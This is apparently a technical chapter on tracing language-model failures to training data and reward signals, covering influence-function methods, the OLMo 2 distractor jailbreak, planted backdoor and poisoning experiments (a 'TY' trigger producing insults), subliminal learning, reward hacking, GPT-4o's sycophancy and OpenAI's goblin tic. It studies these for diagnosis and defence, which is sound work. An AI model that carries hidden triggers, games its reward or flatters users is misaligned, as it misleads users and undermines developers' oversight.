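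For example, a model with two weights scores its compliance with a request as $s=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, where −1 means refusal and 1 means full compliance. The input $x_1$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ is 1 if the request includes a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, and 0 otherwise. There are ten training examples. Eight are harmful requests without a formatting instruction, of which six have the target −1 and two have the target 1 because somebody mislabelled them. The other two are harmless requests with a formatting instruction, one with the target 1 and one with the target 0, which means partial compliance. Minimising the loss $\frac12(s-y)^2$ over these examples sets each weight to the average target for its feature, so $\theta^*=(-0.5,\;0.5)$.

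No training example combines a harmful request with a formatting instruction, but the model gives that combination a score of $-0.5+0.5=0$, so it no longer clearly refuses. We take this score as $B$. Its gradient is $(1,1)$, and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 0.8 and 0.2.

| Example | $\nabla\ell_z$ | Gradient product $-\nabla B\cdot\nabla\ell_z$ | Influence estimate | True removal effect |
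|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, target 1 (mislabelled) | (−1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.188 | 0.214 |
| Harmful, target −1 | (0.5, 0) | −0.5 | −0.063 | −0.071 |
| Formatted, target 1 | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Formatted, target 0 | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.250 | −0.500 |

The largest contribution comes from a correctly labelled example, the harmless request that the model should fulfil. The raw gradient product would rank a mislabelled example first. The inverse Hessian corrects the order because eight examples constrain the first weight and only two constrain the second. The estimates are too small, especially for the formatted requests, where removing one example removes half the data about the second weight. This error shrinks as the dataset grows. Adding estimates together can also give the wrong effect for a group. The estimates for the two mislabelled examples add up to 0.375, but removing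 both would lower the score by 0.5.

### TracIn, TRAK and LESS

TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training run. When the model takes a step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, its weights move by $-\eta\nabla\ell_z$, and $B$ changes by about $-\eta\,\nabla B\cdot\nabla\ell_z$. Adding this up over every step that used $z$ would give the example's direct contribution. In practice the sum runs over a few saved checkpoints $\theta_k$:

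$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z) = -\sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla B(\theta_k)\cdot\nabla \ell_z(\theta_k).$$

Suppose the two-weight model has one checkpoint at $(0,0)$ and another at its final weights, with a learning rate of 0.1 at each. A mislabelled request scores $0.1\times1+0.1\times1.5=0.25$, and the formatted request with target 1 scores $0.1\times1+0.1\times0.5=0.15$. TracIn puts them in the wrong order for this question because its scores measure each step's immediate effect, without accounting for how later steps reinforced or undid it.

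These calculations can require a lot of storage. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries. A single gradient takes 14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so storing one for each of OLMo 2's preference pairs would take about 5 million gigabytes.

TRAK compresses each gradient $g$ by multiplying it by a random matrix $P$ with only $k$ rows, scaled so that $(Pg)\cdot(Pg')$ is close to $g\cdot g'$. For gradients of length one, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or about 0.01 for $k=8{,}192$. TRAK then corrects for curvature in the compressed space, where the curvature matrix is small enough to invert, and averages over several trained models to reduce the noise from any one run.

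LESS adapts gradient comparison to instruction tuning. It trains LoRA weights, a small set of add-on matrices, and takes gradients only for those. Adam, the optimiser that trains most language models, uses a different step size for each weight and so doesn't move the weights along the raw gradient. LESS therefore rescales the training gradients as Adam does. It then compares gradients by cosine similarity, $g\cdot g'/(\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g'\rVert)$, which ignores their lengths. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, so a plain dot product would favour them whatever they are about. With 8,192 numbers per example, all of OLMo 2's pairs fit into about 12 gigabytes.

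### Do the estimates hold for language models?

The influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Both assumptions usually fail for language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and in some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards. Where it is flat, $H^{-1}$ is infinite. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the diagonal of $H$. This makes the inverse finite but can change the answer. With a constant of 1, each mislabelled request in the two-weight model scores 0.083 and the formatted request with target 1 scores only 0.042, so the order is wrong again.

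*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested the estimates on several tasks and found that they performed poorly. The paper attributes this to approximation errors, uncertainty about whether training has converged, and a mismatch between changes in the weights and changes in behaviour. It also suggests that earlier successes came more from the choice of case studies than from accurate calculation.

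Sindlinger and colleagues got more encouraging results, though from much smaller models. They trained GPT-2-style networks on up to 5.6 billion tokens and chose properties that a filter could remove from the training text, such as words like "anymore" that need a negation. They then trained a second network on the filtered text to check that the removed sentences had mattered. For the "anymore" type, filtering cut accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. After this check, they tested whether influence scores pick out the removed sentences.

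The scores did so on average, but the success rate varied a lot. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the right property. For reflexives such as "himself", the best method reached 30%, while BM25, an ordinary keyword search, had a perfect score. K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, did best on all four grammatical properties. Plain gradient similarity, which doesn't use the Hessian, was the weakest overall.

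Some apparent misses may be correct. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" lacks a reflexive but could still help a network learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Others are artefacts, which the researchers attribute to how they normalised the scores. When they looked for the sources of facts, 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The filtered model shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but the researchers didn't retrain without the top-ranked sentences, so their precision figures don't directly measure how well the scores predict the effects of removing sentences.

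One of their findings is useful to anyone investigating a failure. They compared scores for a correct sentence with scores for an almost identical incorrect one:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z,\,s^+) - I(z,\,s^-).$$

For reflexives and the "anymore" type, the correct sentence alone was not enough to retrieve the relevant data. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sentences share, including topic and style. An investigator who already has a failing and a normal response to the same prompt can apply the same subtraction to them.

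The problem seems to come more from the shortcuts than from the idea of predicting the effect of removing training examples. MAGIC traces effects through the training process instead of assuming that training reached a minimum of the loss, and its predictions closely matched actual retraining. But Sindlinger and colleagues excluded it from their comparison because it scales poorly to many queries.

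### Comparing activations

Gradients with respect to weights are large vectors, and a change in one weight has no obvious meaning. Some newer methods instead compare examples through the network's activations. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, RepT. The same four authors wrote the 2024 critique of influence functions.

RepT describes each example with two lists of numbers from one layer. One is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The other is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, which shows how that activation would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT joins the two lists and ranks training examples by their cosine similarity to the failing example. It uses the layer whose activations differ most from the previous layer's, or the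 last layer if none stands out.

To test RepT, Li and colleagues planted bad examples in fine-tuning data. In one experiment, they mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones. Llama 2 7B then gave harmful answers to 100% of test prompts, against 0.53% after fine-tuning on clean data only. On average, 99.6% of RepT's top 100 examples were planted, compared with 42.5% for LESS. For a backdoor, where the token "TY" in a prompt triggered an insult, the figures were 99.9% and 8.5%. Planted examples made up 5% of the data, so LESS did little better than chance on the backdoor.

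The comparison with clean data shows that the planted examples caused the failure as a group. Li and colleagues did not retrain the model without the examples RepT ranked highest. That test would add little in the harmful-data experiment, where on average about 247 of the top 250 were planted, so removing them would leave almost exactly the clean dataset. It matters more for natural failures, because nobody knows in advance which examples caused them. Planted examples also resemble the failures they cause. RepT ranks examples partly by this resemblance, because half of its description concerns only the prompt, and resemblance was a poor guide in the experiments of Bouadi and colleagues.

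RepT is much faster than the alternatives if the developer has fine-tuned all the weights. For Llama 2 7B, it took 0.43 hours, while LESS took 140. With LoRA on a 70-billion-parameter model, both methods took about the same time, just under five hours.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, use activations without any gradients. Their method suits preference training, where each example contains its own contrast. The gradient of the DPO loss for a pair with accepted response $r^+$ and rejected response $r^-$ is proportional to

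$$-\big(\nabla\log p_\theta(r^+\mid p) - \nabla\log p_\theta(r^-\mid p)\big),$$

so training pushes the model towards the accepted response and away from the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri represent this push by a difference in activations. They run both responses through the checkpoint from before DPO, average the residual stream over the response tokens at one layer, and subtract:

$$v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^+) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^-).$$

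This is the datapoint vector. They describe the failure in the same way. For a prompt that the earlier checkpoint answers with $r_0$ and the later one with $r_1$, the behaviour-change vector is

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0),$$

again with both activations from the earlier checkpoint. Averaging over many failing prompts gives a single probe vector, and the score of a preference pair is its cosine similarity to the probe. A high score means that the pair pushes in the direction in which the model moved. The cosine ignores length, however, so a pair of nearly identical responses can score as high as a pair that differs sharply.

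The same vectors can help to find failures that nobody thought to look for. Xiao and Aranguri randomly sample user prompts and preference pairs, compute the cosine between each prompt's vector and each pair's vector, and cluster the rows and columns of the resulting matrix by similarity. In OLMo 2, one cluster linked prompts whose answers had gained bold headings to pairs that favoured such headings, and another linked greetings to pairs that favoured longer replies. Fresh samples confirmed both changes. Average use of the bold marker rose from 1.1 to 6.1 per response after DPO, and replies to greetings grew from about 20 to 34 tokens.

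A third cluster contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and fulfilled afterwards. Xiao and Aranguri credit their clustering method with surfacing this failure. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, published a web version of the study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. That version says the researchers first noticed the failure in a collection of real user prompts, and it doesn't claim that clustering alone would have found it. A person still has to look at the clusters and decide which are worrying.

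### The OLMo 2 case

After DPO, OLMo 2 7B usually refuses harmful requests, but sometimes complies if the request ends with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", which Xiao and Aranguri call a distractor. They sampled 100 responses to each of 120 real user prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged 7.63% of the responses harmful. Before DPO the rate was near zero, with or without the distractor. The rate varied widely between prompts. In an example from Goodfire, the model fulfilled a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor in 95% of samples with the word limit and in none without it.

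To build the probe, the researchers had a Grok model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that drew harmful responses only when the DPO checkpoint received them with a distractor. To test it, they added the probe's direction to the pre-DPO model's activations at layer 20. The rate of harmful responses rose from zero to 29% on prompts with distractors and barely changed on harmful requests without them. This shows that the direction can produce the failure.

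The top-ranked pairs looked mislabelled. Most contained a harmful request, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the accepted response complied while the rejected one refused. One request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. Such labels can arise from the way Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, built the dataset. A pool of 20 language models wrote the responses and GPT-4o graded them. The response with the highest grade became the accepted one, and another chosen at random became the rejected one. When GPT-4o graded a compliant response highest and the randomly chosen one was a refusal, the pair taught the model to comply.

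Xiao and Aranguri then repeated the DPO stage after either removing the top-ranked pairs or switching their labels, so that the rejected response became the accepted one. For comparison, they also chose pairs at random, with LESS, and with a language-model judge that ranked pairs by how much more toxic the accepted response was. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining.

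| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, cut the harmful rate by 63%. This confirmatory retraining on a natural failure is strong evidence that those pairs were a root cause. The remaining harmful rate of 2.86% must have another cause, perhaps mislabelled pairs further down the ranking.

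The table is weaker evidence for ranking the methods. The random removals should have made little difference, but their results range from 6.67% to 8.18%. The published intervals, mostly ±0.2 to ±0.5 points, come from resampling the test prompts and leave out variation between training runs. The 0.75-point gap between the probe and the judge at 30,000 removals may therefore be noise. With LESS, removing 30,000 pairs worked much worse than removing only 12,000 of them. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient scores become noisy for examples less like the failure. But removing irrelevant pairs should leave the earlier gain intact, so the additional 18,000 must have included pairs that taught refusal, unless the result came from an unlucky training run.

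Switching the labels chosen by the probe lowered the rate by 78%, to 1.66%. Switching 30,000 random labels also lowered it, to 4.96%, so random switching would have produced 2.7 of the six points gained with the probe. Random switches may weaken everything DPO teaches and leave the model closer to its earlier state, in which it refused these requests. The capability tests partly fit this explanation. DPO raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 53.8% to 72.5%, but the score was only 68.2% with the probe's switches and 68.5% with random ones. DPO reduced refusals of safe requests on the XSTest benchmark from 14.4% to 6.8%, but they were 11.2% with the probe's switches and 10.8% with random ones. Instruction following doesn't fit, because it improved slightly after switching.

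Removing the pairs did less damage. The GSM8K score stayed at 72.9%, and instruction following changed by less than the margin of error. Refusals of safe requests rose to 9.2%, about the same as after removing random pairs.

The probe ranked all the pairs in 12 hours on one H100 chip for about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. These prices exclude the cost of building the probe. For each of 8,000 prompts, the researchers sampled 100 responses from each of two checkpoints, both with and without a distractor, for a total of 3.2 million responses. Scoring them all with GPT-5-mini would cost about $2,100 at the judge ranking's price per response. The comparison with LESS is fair because LESS used the same 150 selected prompts, but the judge ranking didn't need them. A developer who already has enough failing prompts would avoid the expense of this sampling and scoring.

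The investigators also asked which of the 20 source models had supplied the harmful pairs. They picked the four models whose accepted responses were most overrepresented in the top 3,000 pairs, relative to their share of the dataset. Removing every pair with a response from any of the four lowered the harmful rate to 2.33%. The rate fell to 1.17% when they picked the models with a variant of the probe that compares each pair to the 150 failing prompts separately and keeps the best match. But this approach removes far more data, since the four models picked by the variant had written the accepted response in about a quarter of all pairs. Some of the improvement might come from removing any large part of the dataset. The judge and LESS picked largely different models, and removing those also lowered the rate, to 3.03% and 3.28% respectively. No reported run removed four random models for comparison.

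### Searching the training data for a pattern

Some faults are easy to spot by reading a single example, such as a preference pair that rewards harmful compliance. In other cases each example is fine, and the fault is a correlation across many of them. Developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each with its own purpose and typical wording, and a model can learn to respond to the wording. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURF, which searches for such failures, and TURF, which traces them to patterns in the data.

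SURF needs only query access. The red-teamer describes a type of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. A language model writes 360 prompts per round, each combining up to five attributes like "the query is in Russian", and a judge scores the target model's responses from 0 to 100. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and weights each attribute $a$ by the scores $s_j$ of those that contain it,

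$$w(a)=\sum_j s_j\,\mathbf 1[a\in A_j],$$

where $A_j$ is the set of attributes behind prompt $j$. The next round samples attributes in proportion to these weights. In Claude Haiku 4.5, Murray and colleagues found a tendency to reject correct sums. When a user asks whether 5+8=13, it says no, and then gives 13 as the correct answer. Anthropic's training data is private, so the investigation of that failure ended with the trigger.

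For TURF, they used Tülu 3, another of Ai2's open models. A language model describes each training prompt and each response in ten short phrases, and TURF groups the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. Given a failure, TURF identifies the features that make the response a failure. It then finds the 1,000 descriptions of training responses most similar to those features and counts how many of the corresponding prompts fall in each cluster. The likely trigger is the feature of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

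Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with code, even when they have nothing to do with programming. TURF traced this to formal vocabulary, with 831 hits out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset.

The raw count doesn't correct for how common a feature is. Suppose 60% of all training prompts contain a question, and so do 60% of the prompts that go with the failing behaviour. That feature gets 600 hits although it carries no information. A feature found in 1% of all prompts but 30% of those that go with the behaviour gets only 300 hits, even though it is a much better candidate for the cause. Dividing the count by the feature's overall frequency would fix this.

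The evidence in most of the Tülu 3 cases is correlational, sometimes with an experiment on the prompt as well. One maths dataset often combines LaTeX, a notation for formulas, with answers that use the Python tool SymPy, which Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX to other maths problems raised the model's use of SymPy by 50% and lowered its accuracy, because the model made up the tool's output. This confirms that LaTeX triggers the use of SymPy. It doesn't prove that the dataset taught the model to respond this way, but the match is specific enough to make that likely.

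Murray and colleagues tested two cases by changing the training data. Tülu 3 denies true claims about inventions, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its SFT data includes about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that reject the false premise. The researchers trained models with different numbers of these examples and different numbers of correctly answered questions that named the right inventor. Either removing the false-premise examples or adding true-premise ones reduced the failure, and the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Both the false-premise examples and the lack of true-premise ones therefore contributed to the failure. The false-premise examples came from a larger dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back, and removing the rest of that dataset also made the model less likely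 to contradict users.

In the other case, Tülu 3 often ends two-part maths solutions with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in more than 100,000 of its training examples. Models trained on the same data without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as its source. These experiments used only SFT. In the full Tülu 3 models, DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the behaviours learned in SFT and weakened others, with no clear pattern.

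### Causes that no single example reveals

Rankings work best when a manageable number of examples cause most of the failure, which is not what Sindlinger and colleagues found for facts. They trained a network on Wikipedia and picked the facts it had learned, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They then removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of such a fact, along with sentences that mentioned one half if that half was rare enough, and retrained the network. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%.

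That small drop is the net result of larger losses and gains. The original network answered correctly on about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested, and the new one got 261 of those wrong. It still got about 400 right without the sentences that should have taught them, along with roughly 160 that the original had missed. The researchers attribute such gains to the multiple-choice test, because a city removed from the data is no longer a tempting wrong answer to other questions. Some losses and gains may be due to chance, since the researchers trained each network only once and shuffled the data differently. The 400 correct answers that remained could come from phrasings the filter missed, lucky guesses among a limited set of options, or indirect evidence spread over so many sentences that no short list of examples would contain the cause.

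Li and colleagues say they have not tested RepT on biases that build up from countless examples. The clean retraining results above involve groups of examples that someone could describe, such as mislabelled harmful requests or questions about false inventions. When the cause is spread across many examples, a more promising approach is to score whole sources or kinds of data and then retrain without one of them, as Xiao and Aranguri did with the source models.

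Subliminal learning is even harder to trace to particular examples, because inspecting the data reveals nothing suspicious. In the best-known experiments, a teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers acquires the same preference, even after filters have removed anything that might refer to it. The effect largely depends on the two models starting from the same weights.

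Suppose the teacher's weights are $\theta_0+\Delta$, where the small change $\Delta$ gave it the trait, and the student starts from $\theta_0$. On an input $x$, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\delta=\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and

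$$\delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever $x$ is about, and normally moves a little towards it. This guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its $J$ is different.

A judge that reads the examples, or a tool like TURF that describes them in words, would find nothing here. Gradient methods could in principle detect the examples' influence, but it may be spread thinly over thousands of sequences, none of which stands out. Retraining without the whole file would show that it caused the trait, but only if the investigator already suspects the file. The useful clue is which model wrote the data, but a plain-text dataset may not record that.

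## Did the reward favour the behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses it is trained on, so the developer has no fixed set of examples to search. If a failure became more common during this stage, the reward is a plausible cause. An investigator with access to the reward can test it directly, often without training a model.

### How a reward teaches an unintended trait

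Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they train on a score that approximates it. For open-ended tasks, the score often comes from another language model that acts as a judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write such a score as a sum:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon.$$

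Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $B$ is the sum of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Training pushes up the total, and a model can raise it through $B$ without getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking.

Take a trait that a fraction $p$ of the model's responses to some prompt already have. In a common idealisation, training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. For large $\beta$, the fraction changes by about

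$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{trait}] - \mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{no trait}]\Big).$$

The trait spreads if the responses that have it score higher on average, even if the reward favours something else that tends to accompany it. If almost no response has the trait, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, so a biased reward makes the trait more common only slowly at first.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a similar result by Shapira and colleagues for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Whether training increases sycophancy depends on how agreement and reward vary together in the model's responses before training. A learned reward may favour agreement because people do. Earlier research on preference data found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. Developers often look for bad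 labels by checking whether annotators agree, but this won't reveal a bias that the annotators share.

### Auditing the reward

An audit estimates the gap in brackets. The investigator collects pairs of responses to the same task, one with the trait ($y^+$) and one without it ($y^-$), and computes the average difference in score. This is the uplift, which needs a separate value for each reward component $c$ and each dataset $d$:

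$$u_{c,d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[r_c(x_i,y_i^+) - r_c(x_i,y_i^-)\big].$$

Comparing responses across tasks can be misleading. Suppose stories get an average reward of 0.8 and programming answers 0.5, whether or not they mention imaginary creatures. Creatures appear in 300 of 1,000 stories and in 10 of 1,000 programming answers. Across both tasks, responses with creatures average 0.79 and those without average 0.62, although mentioning creatures doesn't affect the average reward in either task. Adding up a reward's components can also mislead by hiding a bias, because a brevity reward that penalises the trait may offset a style reward that favours it until somebody changes their weights.

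The quickest source of pairs is the rollouts that the developer has already scored, but two rollouts differ in much more than the trait. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead constructs pairs that differ mainly in one feature, such as the amount of jargon. A language model rewrites a response to add jargon, then rewrites the result to remove it. The reward model scores the two rewritten versions, so side effects of rewriting, such as smoother prose, should affect both. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature scores higher, and it would be about 50% if the reward favoured neither version.

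A preference for some feature may also be reasonable. *RewardExplainer* (2026) samples 50 preference pairs for each reward model and generates possible explanations for its choices. It keeps an explanation as a potential bias only if the reward model's choice on that pair differed from the human raters' and the explanation passes counterfactual tests in both directions, adding the feature and removing it. Testing removal is useful because adding jargon might make a text clumsier, a side effect that removing jargon would not have.

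Even a confirmed bias in the reward may not have changed the model. A developer can test whether it did by training with some reward components switched off. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares four training runs that share their data, number of steps, seed and hardware but use different reward terms. The comparison is partly meant to show whether rewarding correct, well-formatted and complete answers makes the model stop reasoning in the language of the question. A control run receives random rewards, which shows how much the behaviour changes when the reward contains no information. The researchers also tested their draft reward for loopholes before training and found three. Catching a loophole at that stage is much easier than removing a learned exploit from the weights.

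### How GRPO can enlarge a small bias

The size of the uplift doesn't determine how strongly the model learns the trait. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or their interaction strengthens sycophancy. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is widely used, shows how the reward and the algorithm can interact.

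For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses and scores them. It then turns each reward $R_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Related algorithms also subtract a baseline such as the mean. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the step that sets GRPO apart is the division by $\sigma$.

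Suppose four responses are equally good, but a quirk in the reward gives an extra 0.1 to the two that mention a goblin. The rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Two wrong maths answers with reward 0 and two right ones with reward 1 would receive the same advantages. (Software that divides by $G-1$ for the standard deviation gives ±0.87 in both cases.) The 0.1 bonus for goblins therefore has the same weight in training as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. This example illustrates a published algorithm, which is not necessarily the one any company uses.

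The bias has this large an effect only because the four responses would otherwise receive the same reward. If their quality varied, so that the rewards were 0.2 and 0.9 without a goblin and 0.3 and 1.0 with one, the standard deviation would be 0.35. Responses with a goblin would then have an average advantage of 0.14, about a seventh of the earlier value. An auditor should therefore compare the uplift with the usual spread of rewards within a group.

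Random noise is magnified in the same way. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that when one response in a group of eight scores slightly higher than seven tied ones, it gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the lead. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved both quality and diversity when the rewards were noisy. But much of the noise averages out over training because it favours different responses in different groups, whereas a bias pushes in the same direction every time.

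### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company used a reward audit to explain why its models mentioned goblins and gremlins so often. In November 2025, users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

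The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the one named "Nerdy" had a system prompt with an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT.

Mentions seemed to increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them and that the system prompt alone did not explain this concentration. It used Codex, its programming agent, to help compare reinforcement-learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

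This reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also appeared without the prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. It concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour, and describes a loop that could have reinforced it. The reward favoured playful responses, some of which contained the tic, and the tic became more common in rollouts. Some of the model's outputs were then used as SFT data, which made the tic more common still. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins.

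OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids talk of creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

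### Testing the goblin explanation

The reward audit is the best evidence because it measures the suspected training signal directly. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets it covered, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive results. If the reward neither favoured nor penalised the behaviour and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time, and a share this high would be rarer with more datasets. But OpenAI compared several rewards, which makes it more likely that one would stand out by chance. It also doesn't report the size of the uplift.

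The audit also doesn't separate the effect of goblins on the reward from the effect of playfulness. A response with a goblin metaphor is probably more playful than one without, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Goblins would spread whether the reward favoured them specifically or playfulness in general, but the remedy would differ. If it favoured playfulness in general, suppressing goblins might lead to another tic. OpenAI could test this by replacing each goblin with an equally playful image and scoring the responses again.

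The parallel rise fits OpenAI's explanation. Suppose training adds the same amount $c$ to the logit of "goblin" with and without the Nerdy prompt. As long as the word is rare, both probabilities grow by a factor of about $e^c$. With invented numbers, training that triples the rate from 0.8% to 2.4% with the prompt would also triple it from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. But goblins in the SFT data, or another reward that applied everywhere, could also have raised both rates together.

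The drop in goblin mentions after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality is weak evidence about training, because the weights of GPT-5.4 stayed the same. Users stopped seeing the kind of response in which most goblins appeared. If the former Nerdy users then saw goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%, whatever the original cause.

Mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, which launched without the Nerdy personality, so the habit does not require that personality's prompt. The loop through SFT data would explain the new rise, but so would a cause that OpenAI has not identified.

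OpenAI reports no controlled retraining. To measure how much each suspected cause contributed, it could train four versions of a model, one with both the Nerdy reward and creature words in the SFT data, two with only one of them, and one with neither. Its fix changed both at once, so even if a successor didn't mention goblins, OpenAI could not tell which change had worked.

Wang and colleagues did run controlled experiments of this type, with a much smaller model. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for answering health questions. A language model judged each response, and a second judge added 0.5 to the score if the response had a particular feature. The four features were certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a specific format. For comparison, the researchers trained models without the bonus.

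The bonus for certain words is the closest match to the goblins. It began to distort training at step 116 on the instruction data and step 91 on the health data, while self-praise took until steps 478 and 460. On the instruction data, the word bonus also lowered the model's score on a test of instruction following from 31.7 before training to 27.3. Training without a bonus raised the score to 33.3.

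In two of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, the model never learned to exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced those features too rarely to discover the reward for them. In the other six, the model tended to adopt a feature sooner if it was more common in good responses early in training. Both results fit the formula for $\Delta p$, although six runs is a small sample. The bonus was also large, since the researchers counted any response with a clean score above 0.5 as a success. The experiments show that rewarding a word can spread it, but they don't show that OpenAI's reward was strong enough to do so.

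The same researchers built an agent that searches training logs for the start of reward hacking, without telling it which bias they had planted. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut the model may have learned, and narrows down when the model began using it. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the reference point in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Such a tool could give a developer a list of suspicious traits to audit, including ones no employee has noticed.

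### GPT-4o's flattery

The goblin investigation pointed to one reward, but a failure can also come from a change in the balance between rewards. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The fuller account in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

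A calculation with invented numbers shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores flattering responses 0.1 lower than other responses, and the user ratings score them 0.6 higher. With the primary reward alone, training discourages flattery. If the ratings get 20% of the weight, the total uplift is

$$0.8\times(-0.1) + 0.2\times 0.6 = +0.04,$$

and training now encourages flattery, even though the primary reward still has four times as much weight. Nothing about the primary reward has changed, so an audit that looked for a fault in it would find none.

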